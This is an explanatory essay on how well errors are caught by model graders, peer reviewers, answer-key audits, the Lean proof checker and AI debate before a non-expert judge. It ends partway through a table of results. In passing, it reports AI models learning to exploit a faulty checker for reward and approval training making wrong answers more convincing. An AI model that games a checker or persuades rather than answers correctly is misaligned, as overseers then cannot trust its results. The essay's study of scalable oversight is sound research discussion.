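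A grader this accurate can still give mostly false warnings when faults are rare. In 10,000 actions with 100 faults, a recall of 85% gives 85 real warnings, and a false positive rate of 2.6% (85% divided by 33) gives about 255 false ones, so about 25% of warnings are real. If 5% of actions are faulty, the odds of a fault rise to 1 to 19, the odds that a warning is real become 33 to 19, and the share of real warnings rises to about 63%.

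A grader with 85% recall would need a false positive rate below 0.9% for at least half of its warnings to be real at the 1% rate. One of the other models may come close. The figures below for the two gpt-oss models are rough because they are calculated from rounded rates.

| Grader | Discrimination | Recall | Sound records flagged | Real warnings if 1% are faulty | Real warnings if 5% are faulty |
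|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.81 | 85% | 3% | 25% | 63% |
| gpt-oss 120B | 0.77 | 96% | 14% | 6% | 27% |
| gpt-oss 20B | 0.69 | 71% | 1% | about 40% | about 80% |

Of the three graders, gpt-oss 20B has the lowest discrimination but the most reliable warnings. This can happen because paired discrimination is the difference between the two rates, while the reliability of a warning depends on their ratio. A hospital with little staff time to check warnings might reasonably prefer gpt-oss 20B, even though it misses more faults.

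A fault rate near 1% is plausible for work that has already passed one check. The rule-based checker found a fault in nine (1.5%) of the 587 unaltered agent records that the benchmark's grader had accepted. In all nine, the agent correctly placed no order but had not looked up the result that would justify the decision. Among all 1,260 agent records, 25% broke at least one rule. At that rate, about 92% of the best grader's warnings would be correct.

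Precision measured in a planted-error test can be very misleading. Ghafouri's test had more than twice as many faulty records as sound ones, so over 98% of the best grader's warnings would be correct.

### Errors planted in journal manuscripts

Medical journals used planted errors to test human reviewers long before anyone tested language models this way. Godlee and colleagues (1998) added eight weaknesses to a paper that a journal had accepted and sent it to 420 reviewers. The 221 who replied commented on an average of two. Removing the authors' names or asking reviewers to sign their reports made no significant difference. The experiment took place at the BMJ, whose editor, Smith (1997), wrote in *Peer review* that nobody found more than five of the errors and 16% found none.

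In *Effects of training on quality of peer review* (2004), Schroter, Black and colleagues planted nine major and five minor errors in each of three reports of randomised trials and asked about 600 BMJ reviewers to assess the reports one at a time. After the first report, one group attended a day-long workshop, another received a self-study package and a third had no training.

| Average number of major errors found, out of nine | Second paper | Third paper, about six months later |
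|---|---|---|
| No training | 2.13 | 2.71 |
| Workshop | 2.96 | 3.18 |
| Self-study | 3.14 | 3.37 |

Training helped reviewers find up to one more major error in the second paper. By the third paper, the difference was smaller and no longer statistically significant.

*What errors do peer reviewers detect* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2008), a later analysis of the same trial, reports that reviewers found an average of 2.58, 2.71 and 3.0 major errors in the three papers, or roughly 30% of those planted. Two such reviewers would together find about half if they caught errors independently. Real pairs probably find fewer, because reviewers tended to notice the same problem. The error they caught most often in all three papers was biased randomisation, a flaw in how patients are assigned to treatments.

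These counts may understate what reviewers can find, because reviewers may stop looking once they have enough reason to reject a paper. In a letter published in Times Higher Education, a reviewer who had unknowingly taken part in one of the BMJ's experiments described listing three fatal flaws, judging the paper unpublishable and offering to look for more if the journal wanted. But reviewers who did not recommend rejection had less reason to stop early, and they found fewer errors than those who recommended it, so stopping early can't explain most of the misses.

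### AI reviewers and planted errors

In 2026, three groups planted errors in research papers and asked AI systems to review them:

| | Papers | Best single system | All systems or models pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* | 10 in psychology | 71% | 93% |
| Nguyen, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* | 24 across eight fields | 72% | 83% |
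| Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers* | 15 in astrophysics | 71% | not reported |
| The same study | 15 in machine learning | 81% | not reported |

The best systems found more than twice the share of planted errors that the BMJ's reviewers had found. The comparison is loose because the papers and errors were different and the systems had more reason to list everything. GPT-5.5, for instance, made 512 comments on Litvak's ten papers and caught 71 of the 100 planted errors, but nobody checked whether its other comments were correct.

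In Litvak's test, the seven errors that every system missed were all deletions. For example, Litvak removed one paper's statement that the researchers had reported all their measures and exclusions. No system asked about this, though a careful reviewer would, because researchers can make a weak result look strong by leaving out unfavourable measures. Model graders had the same difficulty with missing information in medical answers.

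Zubeldia and colleagues planted subtle, clear and blatant versions of each type of error, such as a small misquotation of a cited result, a wrongly attributed method, and a reversed conclusion. This let them test whether a system misses only trivial mistakes. The strongest systems caught 57% to 73% of the subtle errors, and the weakest missed most of the blatant ones.

The design also let them compare ways of reviewing. On the astrophysics papers, their own system, Skepthical, caught 47% of the planted citation errors, and no other system caught more than 27%. Skepthical always retrieves the cited papers, whereas Claude Code, a general-purpose agent, could have done so but never did. On the machine-learning papers, Skepthical had no such lead, probably because the models had already learned more of that literature.

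To look for false alarms, the researchers also ran each system on unaltered copies of the papers. For most systems, a panel of models, helped by software that checked calculations, rated fewer than 10% of the flags as clearly false. Flags about mathematics were false more often, at 30% in astrophysics and 67% in machine learning.

### Real errors in published papers

Son, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *When AI Co-Scientists Fail*, built a benchmark called SPOT from real mistakes rather than planted ones. They searched withdrawn preprints and PubPeer, a website where readers post criticisms of published papers, and kept only errors that the papers' authors had acknowledged. This left 91 errors in 83 papers from 2024 or later. Most were faulty equations or proofs (37), duplicated images (27), or mismatches between text, tables and figures (18). Authors had retracted their papers over 32 of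 the errors and corrected the other 59.

OpenAI's o3, the best model at the time, found 21.1% of the errors, and only 6.1% of the problems it flagged matched one of them. It did much better on equations and proofs, where it found 63% of the errors when given four attempts, but it found none of the duplicated images.

The low precision is hard to interpret because Son and colleagues counted every flag that was not on their list as false. They considered unlisted errors highly unlikely after examining some of the models' output with experts. But ordinary papers can contain many unreported mistakes. In *To Err Is Human* (2025), people checked all 316 flags that an AI system raised on 60 randomly selected AI papers and confirmed 263, or more than four per paper. Most were minor. If SPOT's papers had as many errors, a grader that flagged every error and nothing else would have a measured precision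 of only about 25%, because SPOT lists about one error per paper.

Newer models do much better on part of SPOT. In *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool*, Jayaram, Tyler and colleagues (2026) tested only the 29 equation and proof errors from mathematics and computer science. A single call to Gemini 3.1 Pro found 55.2% of them. Google's tool, which divides a paper into parts and uses more computation on the difficult ones, found 89.7%.

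Jayaram and colleagues compare these figures with the 21.1% from 2025, but that figure covers all of SPOT, including the images. They also accepted any logically equivalent description of an error, while the original scoring also required the model to give the right location. Some of the corrections or retractions may also have been in newer models' training data. The improvement from 55.2% to 89.7% is more convincing, because the model, errors and scoring were the same for both results.

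That test did not measure false alarms, but survey responses from authors who tried earlier versions of the tool on their own conference papers give some indication of them. Only 56% of respondents at a theoretical computer science conference, and 65% at a machine-learning conference, said its feedback was mostly or entirely factual.

### Whether planted errors are easier to find

The main objection to planted errors is that they may be easier to spot than natural ones. A person or program plants an error by changing one detail in a text that otherwise fits together, while a natural error often comes with reasoning that makes it look right.

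Three studies of technical work compared planted and natural errors directly, and they give the objection some support. In *RTLReviewBench* (2026), twelve models reviewed code for computer hardware. They missed 28 of 504 natural bugs, which language models had made while writing the code, but only 9 of 504 bugs planted in the same designs. They rejected the correct designs about equally often in both tests (22% and 21%).

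The gap was wider in *Does a Governed Confidence Score Know When a Text-to-SQL Answer Is Right?* (2026), which tested a system that withholds doubtful answers to database questions. Using checks by a model grader, the system withheld 70% to 90% of the answers with planted errors, but only 43.7% of the wrong answers that the answering model produced itself. It also withheld a third to two-fifths of the correct answers in the test, so even the 43.7% is unimpressive.

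Graders' rankings on planted errors may carry over to natural errors better than their scores do. *DataTrace* (2026) compared planted and natural faults in software that processes data. Almost all the natural faults were logic mistakes that produced no warning, while the planted faults were more varied. Models that did better on one set also did better on the other, but the comparison used only three models and ten natural incidents.

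As with Verma's altered citations, some planted errors may not be real errors, which would make a grader look worse than it is. Nguyen and colleagues examined 40 of theirs and judged 33 to be valid, five ambiguous and two not errors at all. If the same share of the whole set was valid and their best system flagged none of the rest, its true recall would be about 87% instead of 72%. They also warn that a language model wrote the errors, so other language models may detect them more easily, which would make a grader look better than it is.

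Human reviewers can react to the artificial setting too. Some of the BMJ's reviewers discovered that their test papers came from published articles. According to Schroter and colleagues, some of these reviewers assumed the papers must be good, while others realised that someone had tampered with them and looked harder.

Researchers can cover some of the gaps in one design with another:

| Design | What it can measure | What it leaves unknown |
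|---|---|---|
| Plant errors in sound texts | Recall for each type and severity, and the effect of changing one detail | How common such errors are, and whether natural ones are equally easy to find |
| Collect acknowledged errors, as in SPOT | Recall for natural errors | Recall for errors that nobody has noticed |
| Have experts check a grader's flags on ordinary texts | Precision in normal use | Errors that the grader missed |

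*To Err Is Human* tests an error-finding system both by checking the errors it flags in papers and by planting errors for it to find. The system's precision was 83.2%, and in a separate test it found 60% of 90 planted errors. If it finds natural errors equally often, the 263 confirmed mistakes suggest that the 60 papers contained about 440 (263 divided by 0.6), or roughly seven each. If natural errors are harder to find and it catches only 30% of them, the estimate doubles to nearly 15 per paper.

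## Science exams and proofs that few people can check

Researchers who plant an error know the right answer because they have just changed it. Exam writers have to work out the answers themselves, and few other people can check their answers to the hardest science questions. Marking an exam against an answer key takes little expertise, but the grades are reliable only if the key is correct.

### Specialists and skilled outsiders on GPQA

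David Rein and colleagues released GPQA (Graduate-Level Google-Proof Q&A) in 2023 for research on how people can supervise AI systems that know more than they do. Specialists in biology, physics and chemistry wrote 448 questions with four options each. A second specialist in the same field answered each question and commented on it. The writer could then revise the question before a third specialist answered it. Highly skilled people from other fields also tried the questions, with unrestricted access to the web.

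*Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) reports that the specialists, who had PhDs or were working towards them, chose the keyed answer 65% of the time. The figure rises to 74% after discounting clear mistakes they recognised afterwards. The outsiders spent more than half an hour per question on average and scored 34%, compared with the 25% expected from guessing.

Guessing inflated both groups' scores. Someone who knows the answer to a share *k* of the questions and guesses the rest scores k + (1 − k)/4 on average. The outsiders' 34% therefore corresponds to knowing 12% of the answers, and the specialists' 65% to knowing 53%. An outsider grading a chatbot's answer to one of these questions without the key would usually have no sound basis for the grade. A current chatbot could probably help, but the outsider would then be relying on the kind of system they were grading.

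When a specialist disagrees with the answer key, either may be wrong. GPQA Diamond, a subset of 198 questions, reduces this doubt by keeping only questions that both specialists answered correctly and most outsiders got wrong. Suppose that 100 of every 1,000 keys are wrong, and that a specialist picks the keyed answer 70% of the time when it is right and 10% of the time when it is wrong. If the two specialists err independently, both match the key on 441 of the 900 questions with right keys (900 × 0.7²) and on 1 of the 100 with wrong keys (100 × 0.1²). The share of wrong keys drops from 10% to about 0.2%. The filter would still miss a wrong key that reflects a misconception common throughout the field.

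### How Humanity's Last Exam chose its questions

GPT-4 scored 39% on GPQA Diamond when the benchmark came out, and later models did much better. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, and the data company Scale AI then built a harder exam from questions that specialists around the world submitted. The exam, *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), now has 2,500 questions in subjects from mathematics to classics. The best model in the paper scored 8%.

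The organisers first put each submitted question to several leading models and rejected it if the models could answer it. Human experts then reviewed the rest. Their instructions allowed three to five minutes per question and did not require them to solve it.

Removing questions that models answer correctly makes an exam harder, but it also raises the share of questions with wrong answer keys. A model's correct answer won't match a wrong key, so the question seems difficult and stays in. Suppose 50 of 1,000 submitted questions have wrong keys, and the models can answer 80% of the sound ones. The filter removes 760 sound questions and leaves 190, along with nearly all of the 50 faulty ones. The faulty share rises from 5% to about 21%. GPQA Diamond's filter has the opposite effect, because it requires two specialists to agree with the key.

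Human reviewers had to remove those faulty questions, and a few minutes is often too short for that. A reviewer can see in that time whether a question is clear and looks advanced, but they may need to read several papers to find out whether a claim about an obscure reaction is true.

### The audit of the chemistry and biology answers

FutureHouse, which builds AI agents for scientific research, audited Humanity's Last Exam in July 2025. The auditors used their agent Crow to search the research literature for evidence on the official answers to the 321 chemistry and biology questions without images (Ríos, 2025, *About accuracy in Humanity’s Last Exam*). Independent specialists also assessed the answers.

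Peer-reviewed papers directly contradicted about 30% of the official answers and supported about 50%. The other 20% or so depended on how the reader interpreted the question.

One question in Humanity's Last Exam asked for the rarest noble gas on Earth in 2002, as a share of all terrestrial matter. The official answer is oganesson, an artificial element that physicists first made that year, a few atoms at a time. In the forum comment *About 30% of Humanity's Last Exam chemistry/biology answers are likely wrong*, Metacelsus cited it as an example of a "gotcha" rather than a deep question. The answer is also chemically doubtful, because each atom lasts less than a millisecond and calculations predict that oganesson would be a solid at room temperature. A specialist could defend or reject the official answer depending on whether "noble gas" means any element in that column of the periodic table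 or only one that behaves as an unreactive gas.

A published paper that contradicts an answer key is good evidence that the key is wrong, but not proof. The paper may be mistaken or may concern slightly different conditions. Some specialists also know things from laboratory work that nobody has published.

The exam's organisers checked a similar set of questions and added the result to a revised version of their paper. They estimated that experts disputed about 18% of the answer keys in these subjects. When they counted a question as disputed if even one reviewer dissented, the figure rose to 25%, close to FutureHouse's. Much of the gap between the two audits may therefore come from how reviewers' opinions were combined. Medical researchers face the same choice when they decide whether to pool flags or take a majority vote.

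Several groups have since tried to repair the exam. FutureHouse released a smaller set of chemistry and biology questions that it had vetted, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*. *HLE-Verified* (2026) revises faulty questions, keeps those still in dispute in a separate set, and measures how the flaws distort models' scores and apparent confidence. The exam's makers later released HLE-Diamond, a refined version with 1,000 questions. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, reported in October 2026 that Claude Opus 5.5 scored 68% on it.

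### Why wrong keys matter more at high scores

When the best model scored 8%, a few hundred wrong answer keys made little difference because models failed most questions anyway. In November 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 74.2% with tools. At that level, wrong answer keys could account for a large part of the model's apparent errors.

If a share *w* of the keys is wrong, and a model never matches a wrong key, then:

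score = accuracy on sound questions × (1 − w)

The table applies this to both scores. The 3.7% row assumes that 29% of the 321 audited answers are wrong and that every other key in the exam is right. The 18% row assumes that the organisers' figure for one group of subjects holds for the whole exam.

| Share of wrong keys | Highest possible score | True accuracy behind a score of 8% | True accuracy behind a score of 74.2% | Lost marks due to wrong keys, at 8% | Lost marks due to wrong keys, at 74.2% |
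|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.7% | 96.3% | 8.3% | 77.1% | 4% | 14% |
| 10% | 90% | 8.9% | 82.4% | 11% | 39% |
| 18% | 82% | 9.8% | 90.5% | 20% | 70% |

Fable 5.2 fails either nearly a quarter of the sound questions or fewer than a tenth, depending on the row, and the score alone is not enough to tell which.

Wrong answer keys can also change which model ranks first. Suppose 10% of keys are wrong. One model gets 90% of the questions with correct keys right and never matches a wrong key, so it scores 81%. Another gets 88% of those questions right and matches a fifth of the wrong keys, so it scores 79.2% + 2%, or 81.2%. It might match them because it makes the same mistakes as the question writer or because it was exposed to the published answers. The top models are often only a point or two apart, which is close enough for wrong keys to reverse their order.

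Model graders won't correct a wrong answer key. Krumdick and colleagues found that a plausible wrong reference usually leads them to fail correct responses. An expert has to recheck the key, and it is most efficient to start with the questions where several strong models agree on an answer that differs from the key. This catches a wrong key when the models get the question right, but not when they share the question writer's mistake.

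### What a proof checker establishes

In mathematics, a program can check an answer without an answer key if someone writes the proof in a formal language. Lean is the most popular of these languages among mathematicians, and Taylor (2026) describes it in *Lean for the working mathematician* as both a programming language and a proof assistant. Its library, Mathlib, contains a large body of mathematics that Lean has already checked.

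A Lean file has definitions, a statement of the theorem and a proof. A small core program, the kernel, checks whether each step of the proof follows from the logical rules, the axioms and earlier results, and Lean rejects the proof if any step fails. For example, if a proof replaced x − (y − z) with x − y − z, a tired reader might miss the wrong sign, but Lean would reject the step.

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions to or partial progress on 372 open problems. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* reports that each result took, on average, about as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, the company's most expensive consumer service at the time. OpenAI also shared Lean versions of many of the proofs and said it would add more.

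OpenAI withdrew three of its 722 manuscripts a day after releasing them. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) explains that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction that the other two used. None of the three had Lean code, but this is weak evidence for formal checking, because a single error affected all three and more than half of the 722 manuscripts had no Lean code. The stronger reason to trust Lean is that its kernel rejects any proof that contains a sign error of this kind.

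Formal checking is especially useful when most attempts fail. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI gave a model about 4,000 problems. Suppose a model solves 350 of 4,000 problems and writes a wrong but convincing proof for each of the others. A human reader who accepted only 2% of the wrong proofs would let 73 through, so about one accepted proof in six would be wrong. The same arithmetic applies to clinical records, although faults there are rare.

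### What a person still has to check

Lean can verify that the proof establishes the formal statement, but not that the formal statement means the same as the theorem in the paper.

Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, runs the Xena Project, which encourages mathematicians to use Lean. About 45% of OpenAI's manuscripts came with some Lean code, and Buzzard's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) explains how to interpret that code. His example is based on Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. His Lean version uses "natural numbers" instead of positive ones. It looks right, and Lean accepts it as well-formed, but it is false because Lean counts 0 as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

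Anyone who tried to prove the statement would discover this mistake, because no proof exists. A mistake that makes a theorem easier is more dangerous. If the formal version covered only n = 4, Lean would accept a short proof, since Fermat proved that case in the seventeenth century. The file would compile without any warning that the rest of the theorem was missing.

Some of OpenAI's Lean files cover less than the papers they accompany. Buzzard writes that of 290 theorems with Lean code, about 38 have code that does not even state the paper's main theorem. One manuscript claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a problem in commutative algebra open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean file is Corollary 5.4 of the paper, not the conjecture. Buzzard calls this result "already an impressive achievement". OpenAI had never said that every Lean file proved its paper's main theorem,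 but readers who see a Lean file may assume that it does.

OpenAI's December 2026 papers on the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture have a similar gap. The conjecture says that any smooth space with the topology of a four-dimensional sphere is also equivalent to the standard sphere for the purposes of calculus. GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) reports that Lean accepted a proof that one space is a counterexample, and one is enough to disprove the conjecture. The six papers also claim that infinitely many such spaces exist, but readers still have to rely on the written arguments for that.

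A Lean expert can usually compare a short formal statement with the paper quickly. The job becomes much larger when Mathlib lacks the necessary definitions. Buzzard gives two examples:

- A formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, a famous open problem in geometry, depends on more than 10,000 lines of code beyond Mathlib. These lines contain no proof of the conjecture, only what Lean needs in order to state it.
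- The company Axiom formally proved the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of a large part of algebra. The file with the statement draws on more than 250,000 lines of AI-generated code. About 5,600 of them hold the definitions that a reader would need to check.

Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked Axiom's definitions of the sporadic groups, the 26 exceptional cases in the classification. He considers the proof the best evidence that the statement is right. If a definition had left out one of the groups, the classification would be false and Axiom could not have proved it. But a definition that was too broad could let in groups that don't belong and leave the theorem true and provable but weaker.

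Leech and colleagues counted complete Lean proofs for 42% of the results in OpenAI's release, but noted four days after publication that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. A month later, Buzzard wrote that people had still not checked this systematically, though he saw no reason to expect the checks to fail.

Someone also has to run the code. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, he received 13 million lines, and his computer ran out of memory. He told the company that he could not vouch for the proof until he had seen it compile. Anthropic gave him access to a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory, and the code compiled there.

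The checker can also be faulty. In 2026, Lean's developers found a bug in the kernel that could have let a false proof through. An AI system rewarded for proofs might look for such a bug, as the models in Egashira and colleagues' experiment learned to exploit a faulty checker. Lean also lets users assume a statement without proving it, so a reader has to check which assumptions a proof uses. Independent checkers can recheck a proof and list its assumptions, which makes these problems easier to rule out than a misleading statement.

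AI has made formal proofs much easier to write. Taylor offers instructions that any mathematician with a subscription to a leading model can use to check their own results. They already know what they meant to prove and can compare the formal statement with it. That comparison is missing when AI writes thousands of files that nobody has read. Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026), in *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, support a large, coordinated effort to formalise the subject but are "deeply concerned" by calls to do it as fast as possible. They warn that doing it badly will waste resources at best and will more likely cause lasting damage.

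### More papers than reviewers can read

Formal checking also does not establish whether a result is interesting, new or clearly explained. Conferences and journals rely on human reviewers to decide this, and AI has made papers far easier to produce. The Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC), one of the main conferences in theoretical computer science, received about 800 submissions a year in 2025 and 2026. Its organisers expected 1,200 to 1,600 for 2027, and the public list, *STOC 2027 Submissions*, contains 1,665.

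The programme committee has 99 members. If they did all the reviewing themselves, with three reviewers per paper, each would review about 50 papers, up from 24 at the earlier volume. They can ask outside experts for help, but other conferences are growing too and need many of the same people. Submissions to ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, rose from 20,000 to 60,000 in a year.

STOC's *Explaining the New Policies* gives a further reason for changing the rules. With AI, people can now make progress on important open problems without understanding the problem or the field. Such authors may be unable to answer basic questions about their own papers. The committee adopted five changes as an experiment:

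- Each author may submit at most five papers.
- Submissions carry the authors' names, so that people stand behind their work.
- Submissions are public, which discourages unfinished drafts and lets reviewers use language models without breaching confidentiality.
- Each paper needs a video in which an author explains it.
- Authors and reviewers may use language models if they disclose it. Reviewers must still make their own judgments.

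STOC's *Call for Papers* adds that every listed author must be human and takes responsibility for the submission.

The videos run for 20 to 30 minutes. According to STOC's *Author Video Instructions*, at least one author must appear on screen and present the work in person, although AI may help with the slides. The talk should cover the main ideas of the proof and how the authors overcame the difficulties. Authors can't use it to supply a missing proof or correct an error in the paper. The organisers treat a paper without a video as withdrawn.

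A video tests whether an author understands a proof, which is only indirect evidence that the proof is correct. An author who has worked through every step is more likely to have noticed a gap. But someone can give a clear, sincere talk about a proof that contains a sign error, and an author who explains things badly may have a correct proof. The rules still allow reviewers to reject a paper for a poor talk without considering its technical merits.

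Watching all 1,665 videos, at 25 minutes each, would also take nearly 700 hours. Reviewers don't have to watch them, and the committee expects them to be most useful when a reviewer suspects that the authors don't understand an AI-written paper. The requirement may do more to reduce the number of submissions, because authors can now generate another paper quickly but still have to spend time recording a talk.

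None of the five changes requires a formal proof. When a paper includes one, reviewers could spend less time checking individual steps and more time judging the statement and its importance. They still have to find errors in other papers by reading, and the BMJ's reviewers missed most planted errors that way.

### Why medicine and law have no proof checker

Lean can check a theorem because the definitions and axioms determine what follows from them. Whether a number is prime depends only on the definition of a prime, while a claim about a drug or a legal right also depends on outside facts, such as experimental results or court rulings.

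A program can do part of the checking by proving what follows from stated premises. If a patient takes methotrexate only on Mondays and today is Thursday, it can prove that the patient should not take a dose today. But it can't prove that weekly dosing is safer than daily dosing for people with arthritis. That conclusion came from trials and reports of harm, whose reliability someone had to judge. Later evidence can overturn a medical premise even if the reasoning from it was valid.

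Legal rules resemble axioms in that legislatures and courts write them down, and a program could apply some of them. It could calculate the last day for an appeal from the date of the judgment and whether the limit was 30 or 60 days. But many rules depend on words such as "reasonable", which courts apply case by case. Two judges can accept the same facts, read the same statute and reach opposite conclusions without either making a logical mistake. Courts can also change the rules, whereas a valid proof stays valid. An answer that relied on the "undue burden" test for abortion laws could be correct in 2021 and wrong in 2023.

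Translating ordinary language into a formal statement is difficult even without these problems, and the FOLIO and MALLS datasets contain many faulty translations. Mathematicians have spent more than a century making their definitions precise, and they still have to check that a Lean statement matches what they meant. Doctors and lawyers would have to agree on formal versions of terms such as "severe" or "good faith" before a checker could use them.

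Narrow checkers can still catch serious mistakes, as Ghafouri's rule-based program did with skipped laboratory tests. Prescribing software could block a daily methotrexate order for arthritis, but to avoid blocking daily orders for cancer, it would also need a diagnosis that a clinician had recorded correctly.

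## Debate before a judge who is not an expert

A proof checker can't settle a claim about a drug or a cell, so someone, often a non-expert, still has to weigh the evidence. To help with this, Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate in 2018. Two AI systems argue for different answers to a question, and a judge who knows less than either system chooses between the answers.

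A model with no opponent to object may learn to persuade its judge instead of answering correctly. Wen and colleagues showed in 2024 that training on human approval can make a model's wrong answers more convincing (cited in Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026, *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*).

### One debate, turn by turn

One of the questions in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) concerns mirror-image molecules. The building blocks of proteins can exist in left-handed and right-handed forms, and life on Earth uses one form almost exclusively. A mirror protein is made from the other.

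The judge sees two statements, picks the one that seems true, and gives a confidence from 0 to 100. According to the first, which is true, scientists have made mirror proteins and now worry about the risks of whole mirror organisms, although these are decades away. According to the second, experts see no reason to worry because nobody has made even a mirror protein.

Two copies of the same model then argue for three rounds, each defending one of the statements in at most 100 words per turn. They write at the same time, so each sees the other's latest argument only in the next round. The debate below is invented but follows these rules.

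1. The debater with the true statement writes that chemists made a mirror version of an HIV enzyme in 1992. The opponent writes that mirror biology is speculation and that experts don't worry about things nobody can build.
2. The first debater points out that the opponent's case fails if even one mirror protein exists, and that the HIV enzyme is one. The opponent replies that the 1992 molecule was only a short synthetic chain, not a real protein.
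3. The first debater answers that the chain had all 99 building blocks of the natural one, and that the mirror enzyme worked on mirror-image targets. The opponent repeats that a synthetic chain doesn't count.

The judge then picks a statement again. The original question was about expert opinion in an unfamiliar field, but the remaining dispute is whether a working enzyme with 99 building blocks per chain is a protein. A non-expert has a much better chance of answering that.

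Debate relies on a condition from Irving, which Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) summarise in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* as "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If it holds, a system trained to win debates should learn to avoid claims that its opponent can refute.

The example also has a weakness, because the judge has only the first debater's word that the enzyme exists, and a bolder opponent could deny it. Something similar happened in a real debate about US policy on supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, from the study by Carro and colleagues. One debater cited Concorde, which entered commercial service in 1976. The other argued that the United States could not have banned something that didn't "functionally exist". A judge who remembers Concorde can settle this, but anyone else has to decide whom to believe.

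### Consultancy as the comparison

Researchers test whether the opponent makes a difference by comparing debate with *consultancy*, in which a single AI system argues for one answer and the judge asks it questions. They assign the consultant the right answer half the time and the wrong answer otherwise, so a judge who always believed the consultant would be right 50% of the time.

Michael and colleagues designed consultancy as a worst-case version of training on human approval, where a model argues equally well for anything. Consultancy is easy to beat because the consultant argues for the right answer only half the time, while ordinary chatbots are right more often than that. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) acknowledge this in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, where they also test an "open" version in which the AI system argues for the answer it chooses itself.

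On questions where the judge had the same information as the consultant, the system chose correctly 84% of the time. A judge who always agreed would score 84% but catch none of the errors. The judges in open consultancy were similar, following the consultant about as often when it was wrong as when it was right. When an opponent challenged the chosen answer, the judges rejected wrong answers much more often, though they also rejected more of the right ones.

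### Judges who had not read the text

The first successful experiments used questions from QuALITY, a reading test based on long stories. Debaters could read the story and quote from it, and software confirmed that the quotations were real. The judge saw only the arguments and quotations, not the story.

Michael and colleagues used people, including members of New York University's debate team, as both debaters and judges. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) used language models as debaters and tested human and model judges.

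| Debaters | Judges | Judge alone | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People (2023) | People | not measured | 74% | 84% |
| Models (2024) | People | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| Models (2024) | Models | 48% | 54% | 76% |

A model judge that could read the story was right 92.5% of the time, so debate recovered much, but not all, of the accuracy that the other judges lost by not being able to read it.

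Greater skill in arguing seems to make the judge more accurate in a debate but less accurate in a consultancy. This happened with model judges when Khan and colleagues selected more persuasive arguments. The judges' mistakes in the 2023 experiment fit the same pattern. In 46% of the wrong verdicts after debates, the debater with the right answer had missed an important argument or piece of evidence, which a better debater might have found. In 52% of the wrong verdicts after consultancies, the consultant had obscured the relevant evidence, which a better consultant could do more often. A lack of skill may also explain why debate did no better than consultancy when Michael and colleagues used GPT-4 as the debater.

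### Judges who lacked expertise

Unlike these judges, a person grading a medical answer can usually open the guideline or journal article, but may not understand it well enough to see that the answer is wrong. Verified quotations can help a judge who hasn't read the source, but they don't give a grader the years of training needed to understand it.

Kenton and colleagues (2024) separated the two situations. They used nine sets of questions, with Gemini 1.5 Pro as the debaters and four models as judges. In three of the sets, the debaters had a text that the judge could not see. In the others, everyone had the same information, and a weaker judge differed from the debaters only in ability. GPQA, the science test that skilled outsiders mostly failed, appeared in both forms, with and without an expert's explanation of the answer for the debaters to quote.

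Where the judges lacked a text, three of the four did better with debate than alone, though reading the text themselves would have helped them more. Where they had the same information, debate still beat consultancy but had little advantage over answering without help:

| Judge, on text questions with equal information | Debate compared with answering alone |
|---|---|
| Gemma 7B, the weakest | worse |
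| GPT-3.5 | slightly better |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | no significant difference |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, the same model as the debaters | worse |

The two judges of intermediate strength are the best test of debate, and debate helped only one of them. The weakest judge may have been unable to follow the arguments, and the strongest was hearing arguments from a copy of itself, which could give it no new information.

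Debate can also fail when the judge doesn't recognise that a debater's objection is right. Of 12 wrong verdicts on logic puzzles, 11 came from the judge's own faulty logic, often after the losing debater had correctly identified the flaw.

These experiments used models that are now old, and nobody had trained the debaters to debate. The theoretical arguments for debate depend on such training, so the results are only indirect evidence about how well a trained system would do.

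### People judging unfamiliar science

In October 2026, Carro and colleagues tested judges without hiding a text from them. They wrote 100 pairs of statements like the one about mirror proteins, covering ten topics such as nuclear fusion, exoplanets and lab-grown embryo models. The debaters were copies of Claude Opus 4.5. The researchers analysed 507 decisions by people and more than 75,000 by models.

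The judges had no special knowledge of the topics and could not look anything up. Each first chose which of two general statements they believed, such as that scientists have or have not made mirror molecules. About half chose the true statement and half the false one. They then gave a verdict on the more specific pair of statements before and after reading the arguments, so the researchers could see how often debate corrected them and how often it misled them.

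The main experiment had 92 judges. Another 232 people read a debate and gave a verdict before discussing it in a group, so their first two verdicts can serve as further evidence. The table gives the results. The numbers of people who switched are calculated from the published percentages.

| Procedure | Judges | Right before | Right after | Switched to the right answer | Switched to the wrong answer |
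|---|---|---|---|---|---|
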